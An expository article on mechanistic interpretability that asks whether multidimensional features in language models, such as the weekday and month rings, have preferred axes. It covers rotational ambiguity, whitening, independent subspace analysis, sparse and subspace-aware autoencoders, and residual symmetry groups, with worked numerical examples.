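# Whether a multidimensional feature has preferred axes: rotational ambiguity inside a feature subspace and what reduces it

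## Feature blocks, coordinates and what it means to identify a basis

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained neural network computes by examining the numbers inside it. A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it has a list of numbers for each token, called the activation. A list of d numbers is also a point in d-dimensional space, where d is 768 in the smallest GPT-2 model and in the thousands in larger models.

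Much of the field has assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in that space, and that the more strongly a text evokes the concept, the further its activation lies along that direction. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) recovered many such directions from a one-layer model in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that reconstructs each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary.

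A single direction suits a concept that varies in amount, but it suits the days of the week badly, because a line from Monday to Sunday puts those two neighbouring days farthest apart. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found the seven days in order around a circle in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and the twelve months likewise. For months, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the circle to text, where how often two months occur together depends only on the interval between them. Some concepts need more than two dimensions. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) describes stars and constellations on a sphere, which takes at least three dimensions, in the activations of Mistral Large 2. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*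 (2026), a running count of characters follows a curve through six dimensions.

A subspace of this sort, with two or more dimensions that together carry one feature, is a feature block. To put numbers on it, choose perpendicular directions of length one inside the block and write them as the columns of a matrix V. These are the axes, or basis, and "orthonormal" is the usual word for axes that are perpendicular and of unit length. An activation x, measured from the centre of the block's points, then splits into

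x = Vc + r

where c holds the coefficients, one number per axis for how far x extends along it, and r is the rest of the activation, everything outside the block. Reading the coefficients off takes one multiplication, c = Vᵀx, where Vᵀ is V with rows and columns exchanged.

Engels and colleagues conjecture that a whole activation is a sum of such terms, one for each of a very large number of blocks, with few blocks active at a time and any two of them nearly perpendicular. Because the blocks are not exactly perpendicular, other features add a small amount to the component in the plane, and c includes that amount. The formula also makes a simplification by using the same directions to write a feature and to read it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the two directions can be almost perpendicular unless the lengths of both vectors are kept close to 1.

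A multidimensional feature can still be linear. In *Circuits Updates* (2024), Anthropic's informal research notes, Chris Olah observed that the older definition of a feature conflated the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they combine by addition and strengthen by scaling. A feature that occupies a plane can satisfy the second claim without the first. Each point on a ring in that plane has its own ray from the centre, and each ray has a fixed meaning, but Olah writes that the rays "aren't privileged" because there are infinitely many of them. He left open whether such a feature has a privileged basis, meaning a few directions that describe it more naturally than any others.

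### The same two days in two sets of axes

The ideal weekday ring has seven evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1, with neighboring days 51.4 degrees apart. We number the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday. With one choice of axes, v₁ and v₂, day α has the coefficients (cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7)). Now we turn both axes by 30 degrees, in the direction from Monday toward Tuesday, and leave the points where they are.

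| Day | Coefficients in the first axes | Coefficients after the axes turn by 30° |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | (1, 0) | (0.866, −0.500) |
| Tuesday | (0.623, 0.782) | (0.931, 0.365) |

All four coordinates have changed, but neither activation has moved. The new first axis is 0.866v₁ + 0.5v₂ and the new second axis is −0.5v₁ + 0.866v₂. Monday is now 0.866 times the first axis minus 0.5 times the second, which is (0.75 + 0.25)v₁ + (0.433 − 0.433)v₂ = v₁, the same as before. The same calculation for Tuesday gives 0.623v₁ + 0.782v₂, which is also unchanged. The distance between the two days is 0.868 in either column.

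The 30-degree turn is an orthogonal transformation, a linear map that preserves lengths and angles. In a plane, these maps are the rotations about the centre and the reflections across lines through it. In d dimensions, they form the group O(d). A reflection reverses the order of the days, so whether the week runs clockwise depends on the chosen axes, as Monday's position does.

Real rings are less regular than this. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences that name a clock time and a day, averaged the activations for each day, and found that neighbouring days were roughly 44 to 60 degrees apart. On ordinary web text, the scatter for a single day was 0.65 of the ring's radius, which is large compared with the 0.90 of a radius between neighbouring days. Much of that scatter was a shift, caused by the preceding words, that was the same for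 all seven days. After they subtracted the shift, the scatter fell to 0.23 of a radius and the points formed seven clusters. Seven separate points are therefore a better idealisation of these activations than a continuous circle.

### Why an interpreter wants axes

Finding a label that fits an axis is weak evidence that the network makes any special use of that direction. On the ideal ring of days, the direction midway between Saturday and Sunday separates the weekend from the other five days, so an interpreter might label it "weekend". However, the ring contains an equally good direction for separating Tuesday and Wednesday from the other days, and one for every other pair of neighbouring days.

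Two interventions with the same description can do different things to the model if they use different axes. Ablation removes a component of the activation to see what the model loses. If an experimenter ablates "the first coefficient" of Monday in the original axes, (1, 0) becomes (0, 0), the centre of the ring, which corresponds to no day. In the turned axes, (0.866, −0.500) becomes (0, −0.500), which is half a radius from the centre and within 9 degrees of Sunday's direction. Steering, which adds a vector to the activation, has the same problem. Pushing along v₁ moves the activation towards Monday, while pushing along the turned first axis moves it towards a point slightly past the midpoint between Monday and Tuesday. Swapping the whole point for another day's point, as Engels and colleagues did, avoids this problem because the result is the same in every set of axes.

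This ambiguity complicates comparisons between models. In *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models*, Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025) trained the same kind of model twice from scratch on gene-activity data. Similar clusters appeared both times, but their coordinates and the straight-line distances between them changed. They therefore look for relations, suitably defined distances and angles, that are the same in every equivalent version of the model. A weekday plane that is ambiguous only up to an orthogonal transformation is an easier case, because such a transformation preserves ordinary distances. But we still can't say that the first coefficient in model A matches the first coefficient in model B unless we have aligned the two planes beforehand.

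### Covariance, whitening and independence

The data can favour some axes over others only through the way the coefficients vary. The simplest measures of this variation are variances and covariances. The variance of a coefficient is its mean squared deviation from its average. The covariance of two coefficients is the mean product of their deviations, which is positive when they tend to rise together and zero when they are uncorrelated. The covariance matrix S contains all the variances and covariances, and the variance along any unit vector a is aᵀSa.

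Principal component analysis picks the direction in which that variance is largest, then the direction of largest variance among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, show that these directions are the eigenvectors of S, the directions that S only stretches, and that the stretching factors (the eigenvalues) are the variances. Each eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, but the ordering by variance otherwise determines the directions, except where two variances are equal. In the clock-time sentences of Gupta and colleagues, the first component accounted for 19.5% of the variance and mostly followed the hour, while the weekday ring occupied the second and third, with 13.5% and 11.5%. Components can in this way identify a plane without necessarily supplying meaningful axes within it.

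Whitening also removes the variances as a source of information. It is a linear transformation z = Wx that gives every coefficient variance 1 and makes all pairs uncorrelated. Most users also subtract the mean, and that convention applies here. After whitening, even an elongated cloud of points has the same variance in every direction. Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015) show in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation* that W need only satisfy WᵀW = S⁻¹. If W satisfies this condition, so does QW for every orthogonal Q, so there are infinitely many ways to whiten the same data, and they differ by an orthogonal transformation. Whitening still simplifies the search for statistically independent coefficients because, as *Independent vector analysis* (2025) notes, only an orthogonal matrix then remains to be found.

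Statistical independence is a stronger condition than zero correlation. Two coefficients a and b are independent if knowing one gives no information about the other, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). In the weekday ring, the products of the two coefficients average to zero over seven equally likely days, so the coefficients are uncorrelated. But they are not independent. The first coefficient is 1 only on Monday, and the second is 0 only on Monday, so these two values occur together with probability 1/7, whereas independence would require 1/49.

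Engels and colleagues use this condition to decide whether a plane holds one feature or two. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into independent parts, or into parts that are never active together, and irreducible otherwise. They give latitude and longitude as an example of a pair that might separate.

A figure in *σ-PCA* (2023), a paper on learning linear transformations, compares a square of points with a circle. Each has the same variance in every direction, so variance cannot determine the orientation of either. In axes parallel to the square's sides, the two coordinates of a point are independent, so an independence criterion can identify those axes. The circle looks the same after any rotation, so no criterion can identify preferred axes for it.

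### Identifiable up to a group

Statisticians call this the question of identifiability. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) considers data of the form X = AZ + μ, where Z is a hidden vector with independent entries, A mixes them and μ is a shift. It examines how much of A and of the distribution of Z can be determined from the distribution of X alone. Knowing the distribution of X is equivalent to having unlimited data, so a larger sample cannot reduce any ambiguity that remains. One such ambiguity has been a problem for decades in factor analysis, a much older method that explains many measurements by a few hidden factors. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) gives its traditional name, "factor rotation", and explains that when the factors are Gaussian, rotated factors fit exactly as well as the originals.

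Full identifiability would mean that only one description fits the data. More often many fit, so we need to describe how they are related. Syrota and colleagues call two descriptions equivalent if they imply the same distribution of data, and *Indeterminacy in Generative Models* (2022) calls the transformations between equivalent descriptions the "indeterminacy set". In the cases that matter here, this set is a group, meaning that applying two of its transformations in succession gives another in the set, as does reversing any one of them. A basis is identifiable up to a group if the data determine it except for transformations in that group.

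The smaller the group of transformations that remain possible, the more precisely the data determine the basis. Principal axes with unequal variances are identifiable up to sign, which in a plane leaves four sign choices for the same two axes. If every rotation and reflection remains possible, the basis is identifiable only up to O(2), and no axis is preferred.

The same idea applies to interventions as well as to descriptions of data. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) calls a steering vector identifiable if no other vector, apart from its multiples, yields the same outputs for all prompts and all strengths. A steering vector can fail this test even when the experimenter sees all of the model's outputs. The later layers act on a small added vector approximately as a matrix does. If that matrix sends some direction to zero, then to the same approximation,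 adding any amount of that direction to a steering vector doesn't change the output.

Whether a weekday ring has preferred axes can mean three things. The first is whether the activations determine the plane. The second is whether, if they do, the arrangement of the points in the plane also determines the axes, perhaps up to a short list of alternatives. The third is whether the rest of the network responds differently to some directions in the plane than to others. The second and third questions can have opposite answers. The points of a perfectly even ring give no reason to prefer any axis, yet a later layer could read a single direction and ignore the one at right angles to it. It is also possible for an uneven cloud of points to have axes that are easy to recover statistically, even though nothing later in the network depends on them.

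## Why the data fix the subspace but not the axes inside it

The 30-degree turn of the weekday axes is one instance of an identity that holds in every feature block. Let M be any invertible d × d matrix, meaning one whose effect another matrix, M⁻¹, undoes. Then

Vc = (VM)(M⁻¹c)

because M and M⁻¹ cancel. The columns of VM are a new set of axes for the same block, and M⁻¹c holds the coefficients that go with them. Both sides are the same activation, number for number, so the data cannot favour V over VM.

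M need not be a rotation. For instance, a shear could keep v₁ and replace v₂ with v₁ + v₂. Monday's coefficients would stay at (1, 0) and Tuesday's would change from (0.623, 0.782) to (−0.158, 0.782), while both activations stayed the same. However, the new coefficients distort distance, putting the two days 1.40 apart when their activations are 0.868 apart.

The block does not depend on the choice of axes. The projector P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, which extracts an activation's component in the block, stays the same when VM replaces V because each M cancels with its inverse. Two interpreters who use different axes therefore assign the same part of the activation to the feature and differ only in the coordinates they use to describe it.

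Whitening rules out the shears. Suppose c is already white, so its covariance matrix is the identity I. The coefficients M⁻¹c have covariance matrix M⁻¹(M⁻¹)ᵀ, which equals I only if MMᵀ = I, so M must be orthogonal. The shear is not orthogonal, and on the whitened week it gives the first coefficient a variance of 2 and a covariance of −1 with the second. An invertible d × d matrix has d² free entries, and whiteness imposes d(d+1)/2 conditions on them, one for each variance and one for each pair of coefficients, which leaves d(d−1)/2 free numbers. In a plane, the only free number is the angle of rotation, though there is also a choice of whether to reflect. In a six-dimensional block, 15 of the 36 free numbers remain.

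Requiring orthonormal axes has the same effect, because (VM)ᵀ(VM) = MᵀM when V is orthonormal. Both requirements are conventions about units and angles. They rule out some descriptions but provide no evidence about the rest.

### Independent subspace analysis

So far we have taken the block as given. The data can identify it only if something distinguishes it from the rest of the activation, and the best-developed theory uses statistical independence. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses the earlier model of mixed independent entries, written here as X = AS with an invertible A. Independent subspace analysis relaxes this model by dividing S into groups, S = (S₁, …, S_k), and requiring independence only between groups, so the entries inside a group may depend on each other in any way. Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz, in *Separation Theorem for Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions*,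 give the example of a party where separate groups of guests discuss unrelated topics.

This definition is still too loose, because putting all of S into one group satisfies it. In *Towards a general independent subspace analysis*, Theis therefore requires every group to be irreducible, meaning that no invertible change of coordinates can split off a smaller part that is independent of the rest. His uniqueness theorem also assumes that X has finite covariance and that no Gaussian variable can be split off from it as an independent part. Under these assumptions, a decomposition into irreducible groups exists and is unique up to reordering groups of equal dimension and applying an invertible linear map inside each group. A second version of the theorem allows Gaussian parts and pools them in one subspace, which is also determined only up to an invertible linear map inside it.

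Theis only sketches the proof. Its main step shows that every irreducible independent part that can be extracted from the data matches one of the original groups, up to an invertible map. *Independent subspace analysis is unique, given irreducibility* (2007) also sketches a proof and places no restriction on the sizes of the groups. Gutch and Theis (2012), in *Uniqueness of linear factorizations into independent subspaces*, prove uniqueness for any X with finite covariance and point out that the dimensions of the groups are also unique. Under these assumptions, the data therefore determine how many dimensions a feature occupies.

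Theis tested the algebraic core of a recovery method on artificial matrices. He took 100 matrices of size 40 × 40, each built from the same ten blocks of one to six dimensions, mixed the blocks with a random orthogonal matrix, and added noise at about a third of the signal's power. The method was not given the block sizes but found them all correctly. It also recovered the blocks, up to a change of axes inside each and the order of blocks of equal size.

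None of these theorems uses the shape of the distribution inside a group. The distribution of each Sᵢ is one of the unknowns, so if a group's points fill the shape of a letter R, the same letter turned by 40 degrees is an equally acceptable answer, provided the matching columns of A turn the other way. In *Independent Process Analysis without A Priori Dimensional Information*, Póczos, Szabó and colleagues hid four planar sources shaped like letters, three solid shapes and three sources of higher dimension in a 60-dimensional time series. Their algorithm recovered the subspaces, but the theory guarantees each source only up to an orthogonal transformation.

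A source shaped like the letter R has no rotational symmetry, so anyone who knew its shape in advance could set it upright. Independent subspace analysis leaves the rotation inside a group undetermined because it makes no assumption about the group's shape, so this ambiguity is little evidence that the data are symmetric. The ambiguity is greater if the mixing is nonlinear. *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (2023) identifies irreducible groups only up to an invertible function inside each one, which may bend the R as well as rotate it.

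The weekday ring meets the irreducibility requirement. If two coordinates in its plane were independent, every value of the first could occur with every value of the second, so the seven days would form a grid, perhaps with slanting rows. A flat grid with more than four points has at least three on one straight line, but a line meets a circle at most twice. The same argument applies to the twelve months. It does not apply to a ring of four equally spaced points, which the seasons might form, because those points make a square, and the coordinates along its sides are independent. Adding the same Gaussian scatter in every direction around each day does not make the ring reducible, since any coordinates that were independent for the blurred ring would also be independent for the sharp one.

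The assumptions that the ring is independent of everything else and that A is invertible are both harder to defend in a language model. An invertible matrix can't have more columns than the activation has dimensions, but the sum of blocks that Engels and colleagues conjecture may need many more.

### A Gaussian plane and a uniform circle

Gaussian parts are excluded because rotation leaves a white Gaussian unchanged. Its density in a plane is proportional to exp(−(c₁² + c₂²)/2), which depends on a point only through its distance from the centre. This expression is also the product of exp(−c₁²/2) and exp(−c₂²/2), so the two coordinates are independent in every set of orthonormal axes. This causes the factor-rotation problem that *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* describes.

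Maxwell's theorem, which dates from 1860, states that only the Gaussian combines these two properties. For a continuous, positive density in the plane the argument is short:

1. Suppose that the coordinates a and b are independent, so that the density is f(a)f(b), and that the density depends only on the distance from the centre.
2. The points (a, b) and (√(a² + b²), 0) are equally far from the centre, so f(a)f(b) = f(√(a² + b²))f(0).
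3. Write h(a²) for the logarithm of f(a)/f(0). The equation becomes h(a²) + h(b²) = h(a² + b²).
4. A continuous function with this property is a constant times its argument. So h(a²) = −ka², and f(a) = f(0)exp(−ka²), which is the Gaussian bell curve.

Textbooks warn that factor rotation is arbitrary, but also report that it often makes the factors easier to interpret. Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, use Maxwell's theorem to explain this. The warning assumes Gaussian factors. If the factors are independent and non-Gaussian, the theorem implies that their joint distribution changes under at least some rotations, so the data contain information about the axes. This argument does not apply to a weekday ring, because no two of its coordinates are independent.

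A Gaussian plane and a uniform circle are both isotropic, so neither has preferred axes, but they differ in whether the plane can be found from the data. A Gaussian plane is reducible in every direction. Two independent Gaussian planes, once whitened, form a round Gaussian cloud in four dimensions. One axis from each plane together span a third plane, which is as independent of the remaining dimensions as the original two planes were of each other. Of the six angles that describe a rotation in four dimensions, two turn the axes within the original planes and four tilt the planes themselves. None of these rotations changes the distribution of the data.

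With two independent uniform circles, the data fix those four angles. Each circle is isotropic but not Gaussian, so by Maxwell's theorem its coordinates are dependent in every set of orthonormal axes. They are also dependent in oblique axes, which make them correlated. Each circle is therefore irreducible, so the uniqueness theorem separates their planes. Only the angle within each plane remains undetermined.

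### Recovering a plane with one-dimensional methods

Ordinary ICA assumes that every coordinate is independent of the others, which is false for data that contain a ring. ICA often finds the plane containing the ring anyway. Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz's separation theorem explains when this works and what happens to the axes.

The theorem concerns entropy, a measure of how spread out and featureless a density is. Among all densities with variance 1, the Gaussian has the highest entropy, 1.419 in natural-logarithm units. After whitening, finding independent groups means finding the orthogonal transformation that minimises the sum of the groups' entropies. Ordinary ICA instead minimises the sum of the individual coordinates' entropies. Szabó and colleagues prove that the second problem can replace the first if, for every direction w of unit length inside a group, the entropy of the coordinate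 along w is at least Σ wᵢ²H(sᵢ), where H(sᵢ) is the entropy of the coordinate along the group's i-th axis.

The proof starts with one output coordinate of a candidate transformation, which is a weighted sum of independent contributions from the different groups. The entropy power inequality gives a lower bound on the entropy of this sum in terms of its parts, and the condition on w gives a lower bound on each part in terms of the original coordinates. Because the squared entries in every row and column of an orthogonal matrix add up to 1, summing over all the outputs shows that no transformation has a smaller sum of coordinate entropies than the original coordinates. It is then enough to run ICA and sort its outputs into groups.

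Spherical (isotropic) sources, such as the uniform circle, meet the condition with equality. Every projection of a spherical source onto a line through its centre has the same distribution, and so the same entropy. For a whitened circle this entropy is ln(π/√2), or 0.798. With two circles the ICA total is 4 × 0.798 = 3.19 for any choice of axes within the two planes, and any coordinate that mixes the circles raises it. An ICA algorithm therefore finds the two planes but returns an arbitrary pair of axes in each, perhaps a different pair after a new random start. With two Gaussian planes the total is 4 × 1.419 for any choice of axes, including axes that mix the planes. The Gaussian sources also satisfy the theorem's condition, and the algorithm returns independent planes, but these need not be the ones that generated the data.

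Theis illustrated this with a small experiment. He mixed an irreducible two-dimensional source with a one-dimensional source and ran three standard ICA algorithms 100 times each. None of them ever reconstructed the mixing matrix, which would have required finding the right axes. JADE and Extended Infomax still found the correct division into a plane and a line, but FastICA did not.

When Póczos and colleagues wrote, it was an open question how far this extends beyond spherical sources. They describe ICA followed by grouping as a heuristic that works in many cases but has no general proof. Szabó and colleagues cover two-dimensional sources whose distribution stays the same after a quarter turn. A ring of twelve equally blurred months has this symmetry because a quarter turn moves every month three places, but a ring of seven days does not.

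### Penalties on length and penalties on coordinates

Interpretability researchers look for features by sparsity more often than by independence. A standard sparse autoencoder minimises reconstruction error plus a penalty on its coefficients, commonly the sum of their absolute values (the ℓ1 norm). Researchers can also make whole blocks sparse by penalising the length of each block's coefficient vector c. This length is the same in all orthonormal axes, because ‖Qc‖² = cᵀQᵀQc = cᵀc for every orthogonal Q. The sum of absolute values can change when the axes rotate, as it does for the ideal weekday ring.

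| Axes turned by | 0° | 30° | 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of any day's coefficients | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of absolute values, Monday | 1 | 1.366 | 1.414 |
| Sum of absolute values, Tuesday | 1.405 | 1.296 | 1.106 |
| Sum of absolute values, average of seven days | 1.268 | 1.275 | 1.276 |

As the axes rotate, the sum for a single day changes by as much as 41 per cent. Over the week these changes nearly cancel, and the average stays within 0.7 per cent of its minimum, which occurs whenever a day lies exactly on an axis. For a uniform circle they cancel completely, and the average is 4/π, or about 1.273, whichever orthonormal axes are used. An ℓ1 penalty can therefore favour some orthonormal axes only slightly over others in the week's plane, and modest unevenness in the real ring could outweigh that preference.

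A sparse autoencoder can also use more than two axes instead of choosing two good ones. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that for points spread uniformly over a circle or sphere, adding any further direction inside the block to an orthonormal basis lowers the average ℓ1 loss if the penalty is not too strong. For example, with a penalty weight of 0.1 and the squared error counted at half weight, the best two-axis code for a point at radius 1, midway between the axes, has a loss of 0.131. Adding a third direction through the point lowers the loss to 0.095. The proof assumes that each point receives its best possible code, and it does not extend to autoencoders that enforce sparsity by keeping a fixed number of coefficients.

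The same paper also gives a result for autoencoders that may use only a few directions per feature. If only one direction can be active for each point on a circle, reconstructing every point to within a tenth of the radius takes 16 directions, and halving the error takes about twice as many. In higher dimensions, the number grows faster as the error shrinks. The dictionary of such an autoencoder contains near-duplicate directions spread across the weekday plane, none of which is an axis of the feature.

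### Whether subspace-aware autoencoders have the same freedom

Dalili and Mahdavi's remedy is to make the block the unit of the dictionary. In their subspace-aware sparse autoencoder (SASA), group k has an encoder matrix Eₖ, which reads r numbers from an activation h, and a decoder matrix Dₖ, which writes them back. A gate keeps the s groups whose coefficient vectors Eₖh are longest and sets the others to zero. The loss is

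average ‖h − Σ DₖEₖh‖² + λ Σ ‖DₖEₖ‖\*

where the first sum runs over the groups that the gate keeps and the second over all groups. The final term is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches in different directions. It pushes each group to use no more dimensions than it needs.

This loss has no preferred axes within a group, because it stays the same when Eₖ is replaced with QEₖ and Dₖ with DₖQᵀ for any orthogonal Q. The product DₖEₖ is unchanged because QᵀQ = I, so each group makes the same contribution to the reconstruction and has the same nuclear norm. QEₖh has the same length as Eₖh, so the gate keeps the same groups. Q can be chosen separately for each group. Replacing Q with a general invertible matrix M, and Qᵀ with M⁻¹, would also preserve every product DₖEₖ, but it would change the lengths that the gate compares. The gate therefore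 reduces the freedom from invertible maps to O(r), as whitening does in the statistical theory.

Dalili and Mahdavi's recovery theorem covers a single feature spread uniformly over a sphere, with the gate keeping one group and a sufficiently small λ. Under these conditions, every global minimum of the loss sends almost all inputs to one group, and that group's map DₖEₖ spans the feature's subspace. The map is unique apart from which group carries it, but the theorem does not determine how the map factors into Eₖ and Dₖ.

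Unlike the loss, the training procedure can favour some axes within a group over others. It rescales every decoder column to length 1, and a rotation of the group's coordinates can break that condition unless the columns are perpendicular. For example, a 45-degree rotation turns two unit columns 60 degrees apart into columns of length 1.22 and 0.71. An auxiliary loss revives coefficients that have stayed inactive, selecting them one coordinate at a time. The optimiser, Adam, adjusts its step size separately for every parameter. Any of these could push a trained group towards particular axes, but that preference would come from the training procedure and would not be evidence of how the language model uses the plane.

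Only some of the paper's measurements depend on the choice of axes. In Mistral 7B, removing the component of an activation in the weekday group's subspace lowered the total probability of weekday names as the next word from 90.0 to 45.2 per cent. The corresponding drop for months was from 86.1 to 40.9 per cent. This intervention uses only the projector onto the subspace, so even a shear of the group's axes would leave the result unchanged. One test in GPT-2 is also independent of the axes. It measures absorption, in which the units that should represent a concept stay weak while others represent it in their place. The test covers ten families of concepts, including weekdays and months, and scores each group as a whole, so the choice of coordinates cannot affect the result. Mean absorption was 23.9 per cent, compared with 46.4 per cent for the best standard autoencoder. The paper's test on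 the first letters of words instead scores single coordinates, so rotating a group's axes could change its outcome.

There is still no guarantee that the subspaces learned from real activations, where many features are active at once, are the right ones. Dalili and Mahdavi cite a result that, when the dictionary is already known, the active groups can be identified exactly if there are fewer than ½(1 + 1/μ) of them, where μ is the largest cosine between directions in two different groups. Their GPT-2 autoencoder keeps 20 groups active, so μ would have to be below 1/39, or about 0.026. Its 4,096 groups of six directions cannot all be that close to perpendicular in 768 dimensions, so the result does not cover that dictionary.

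The evidence that a SASA group captures a real feature is therefore empirical, and is stronger for some groups than for others. One group in Mistral 7B contains the whole ring of months in calendar order. A six-dimensional group in GPT-2 responds to days, months, years and seasons, each in its own region. An interpreter who wants the weekday plane must first find it inside that larger group. The SASA paper acknowledges that learning a subspace "does not automatically yield an interpretable coordinate system" within it, and leaves the search for such coordinates to future work.

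## Which rotations a given distribution leaves open

The theorems on independent subspaces allow any rotation inside a block because they don't use the shape of the distribution there. How much that shape narrows the choice of rotation depends on which orthogonal transformations leave the distribution unchanged.

### The residual symmetry group

Let c be the coefficients of a block in some initial set of axes, measured from the centre. The residual symmetry group G consists of every orthogonal matrix g for which gc has the same distribution as c. G is all of O(d) for an isotropic distribution, but contains only the identity for points that fill the shape of a letter R.

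G limits what any method can find. Take a candidate set of axes and write them as the columns of an orthogonal matrix U, so that the coefficients relative to these axes are Uᵀc. Now turn the axes by some g in G. The new coefficients are

(gU)ᵀc = Uᵀ(gᵀc)

and gᵀ, which reverses g, is also in G. So gᵀc has the same distribution as c, and the new coefficients have the same joint distribution as the old ones. Every variance, kurtosis, entropy or average sum of absolute values that someone might compute from the coefficients comes out the same for gU as for U. A rule that accepts U on such grounds has to accept gU as well.

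The same proof works for any rule that depends only on the distribution and turns with the data, so that rotating all the points by Q rotates the accepted axes by Q. Let R(p) be the set of axes the rule accepts for the distribution p, and let Qp be p rotated by Q. Then R(Qp) = QR(p). If g is in G, then gp = p, so R(p) = R(gp) = gR(p).

A rule that lacks the second property can return a single answer even for a uniform circle. For example, its first axis could be the direction in the plane along which the first entry of the activation grows fastest. That answer depends on the arbitrary order in which the network's designers numbered the entries, and it gives no information about the points in the plane. Software that returns one basis for a circle has to break the tie with a similar rule or through its random starting values.

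A rule can also leave more open than G does. Suppose two independent coefficients follow the same skewed distribution, with a long tail only on the positive side. Swapping them leaves their joint distribution unchanged, but flipping a sign does not, so G has two members. A test of independence still accepts all eight combinations of order and signs, because changing a coefficient's sign does not affect whether it is independent of the other. Fixing the signs takes a further rule, such as requiring the long tails to point in the positive direction.

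### A known shape or a selection rule

Factor analysis writes the observations as x = Bz + ε, with factors z, a matrix of loadings B and noise ε. Moran and Aragam (2026) explain in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* that the way to resolve the rotational ambiguity is to make an assumption that a rotation would violate, either about the loadings or about the distribution of the factors. For a feature block, the loadings correspond to the axes V and the factors to the coefficients c.

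The strongest assumption about the distribution is that its exact shape is known. Suppose an interpreter has a template p₀ and accepts the axes U whenever Uᵀc has the distribution p₀. Any two accepted sets of axes then differ by a member of G, and every member of G gives another accepted set. This rule therefore leaves only the ambiguity that the limit makes unavoidable. However, the template already has its own axes. The ideal weekday ring can be described correctly as seven equal points with one at (1, 0), or as the same drawing rotated by 10 degrees. These two templates select axes that are 10 degrees apart, and the ring provides no basis for choosing between them.

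In *Real and Complex Independent Subspace Analysis by Generalized Variance*, Szabó and Lőrincz (2006) mixed fifty two-dimensional sources, shaped like English and Greek letters, into 100 dimensions. From 30,000 samples, their algorithm separated the letters with an average error of 0.58 per cent. Their error measure is zero whenever each recovered plane matches one original plane, regardless of orientation within the plane, and the recovered letters are rotated and reflected. Knowing the letter shapes would determine the orientation of an R completely, but an H would still fit its template in four ways, because it looks the same after a left-right flip, an up-down flip or a half turn.

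The same paper also tests three spherically symmetric sources, which differ only in how the distance from the centre is distributed. For these sources, the error rises from 1.40 per cent in 20 dimensions to 3.19 per cent in 100. Knowing the exact distribution of distances would not help to orient them, because G is the whole orthogonal group.

An interpreter of a language model seldom has a template, and relies instead on a selection rule, which states a property that good axes should have, such as independence or sparsity. The rule chooses axes based on landmarks in the distribution, such as dense spots, corners and gaps, and different rules can choose different axes from the same landmarks. In the ring of four seasons, the points (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) are equally likely. Requiring independence gives axes parallel to the sides of the square these points form, at 45 degrees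 to the original axes. Minimising the sum of the coordinates' absolute values gives the original axes, where the sum is 1 for every season, compared with 1.414 on the turned axes. Each rule gives a single pair of axes, apart from order and signs, and 45 degrees is the largest angle by which two such pairs can differ.

The two rules also disagree for points spread uniformly over a square. If the sides have length 2, the sum of absolute values averages 1 in axes parallel to the sides and 0.943 in axes along the diagonals. An ℓ1 penalty would therefore favor the diagonals, even though the independent coordinates are parallel to the sides. The two rules can agree when independent coefficients are usually near zero and occasionally very large. This is why heavy tails matter in Rohe and Zeng's result. As Moran and Aragam point out, that result justifies the varimax rotation only for factors with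 a particular heavy-tailed distribution.

Assumptions about the loadings rely instead on how the plane lies relative to the individual entries of the activation. An early version from 1956 requires a triangular B with positive entries on its diagonal, so that the first observed entry depends only on the first factor, the second entry on the first two, and so on. No rotation except the identity preserves this pattern. Moran and Aragam object that it ties the factors to whichever entries come first, although these may have no special status. The requirement also doesn't restrict the plane, because we can always turn the axes until the second one has no component along the first entry.

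A stronger assumption is that each factor has at least two anchor features, which are observed entries that depend on that factor alone. Most planes in a 768-dimensional activation space would have no such entries, whatever the choice of axes. If an interpreter found anchors for a weekday plane, that would be a discovery about the network, and the limit set by G would not apply because the evidence comes from outside the distribution of the coefficients.

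### Symmetries of common distributions in a plane

For a given distribution we can often find G by asking where a transformation could send its landmarks.

| Distribution in the plane | Members of G | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic Gaussian | All of O(2) | The density depends only on the distance from the centre |
| Uniform circle | All of O(2) | A turn or reflection moves points along the circle, which stays evenly covered |
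| Gaussian ellipse with unequal variances | 4 | The direction of greatest variance must stay on its own line, which allows only a change of sign on each principal axis |
| The same ellipse after whitening | All of O(2) | Whitening turns it into an isotropic Gaussian |
| Two independent coordinates with the same symmetric, non-Gaussian distribution | 8 | Either order and any signs give the same distribution, and no other transformation keeps the coordinates independent |
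| n-point cycle | 2n (14 for weekdays, 24 for months) | One point can go to any of n places and its neighbour to either side of it, which settles the rest |
| Circle with one symmetric density peak | 2 | The peak must stay where it is, which leaves the identity and the reflection across the line through it |
| n points on a circle with unequal weights, all different | 1 | Each point can go only to a point of the same weight, which is itself |

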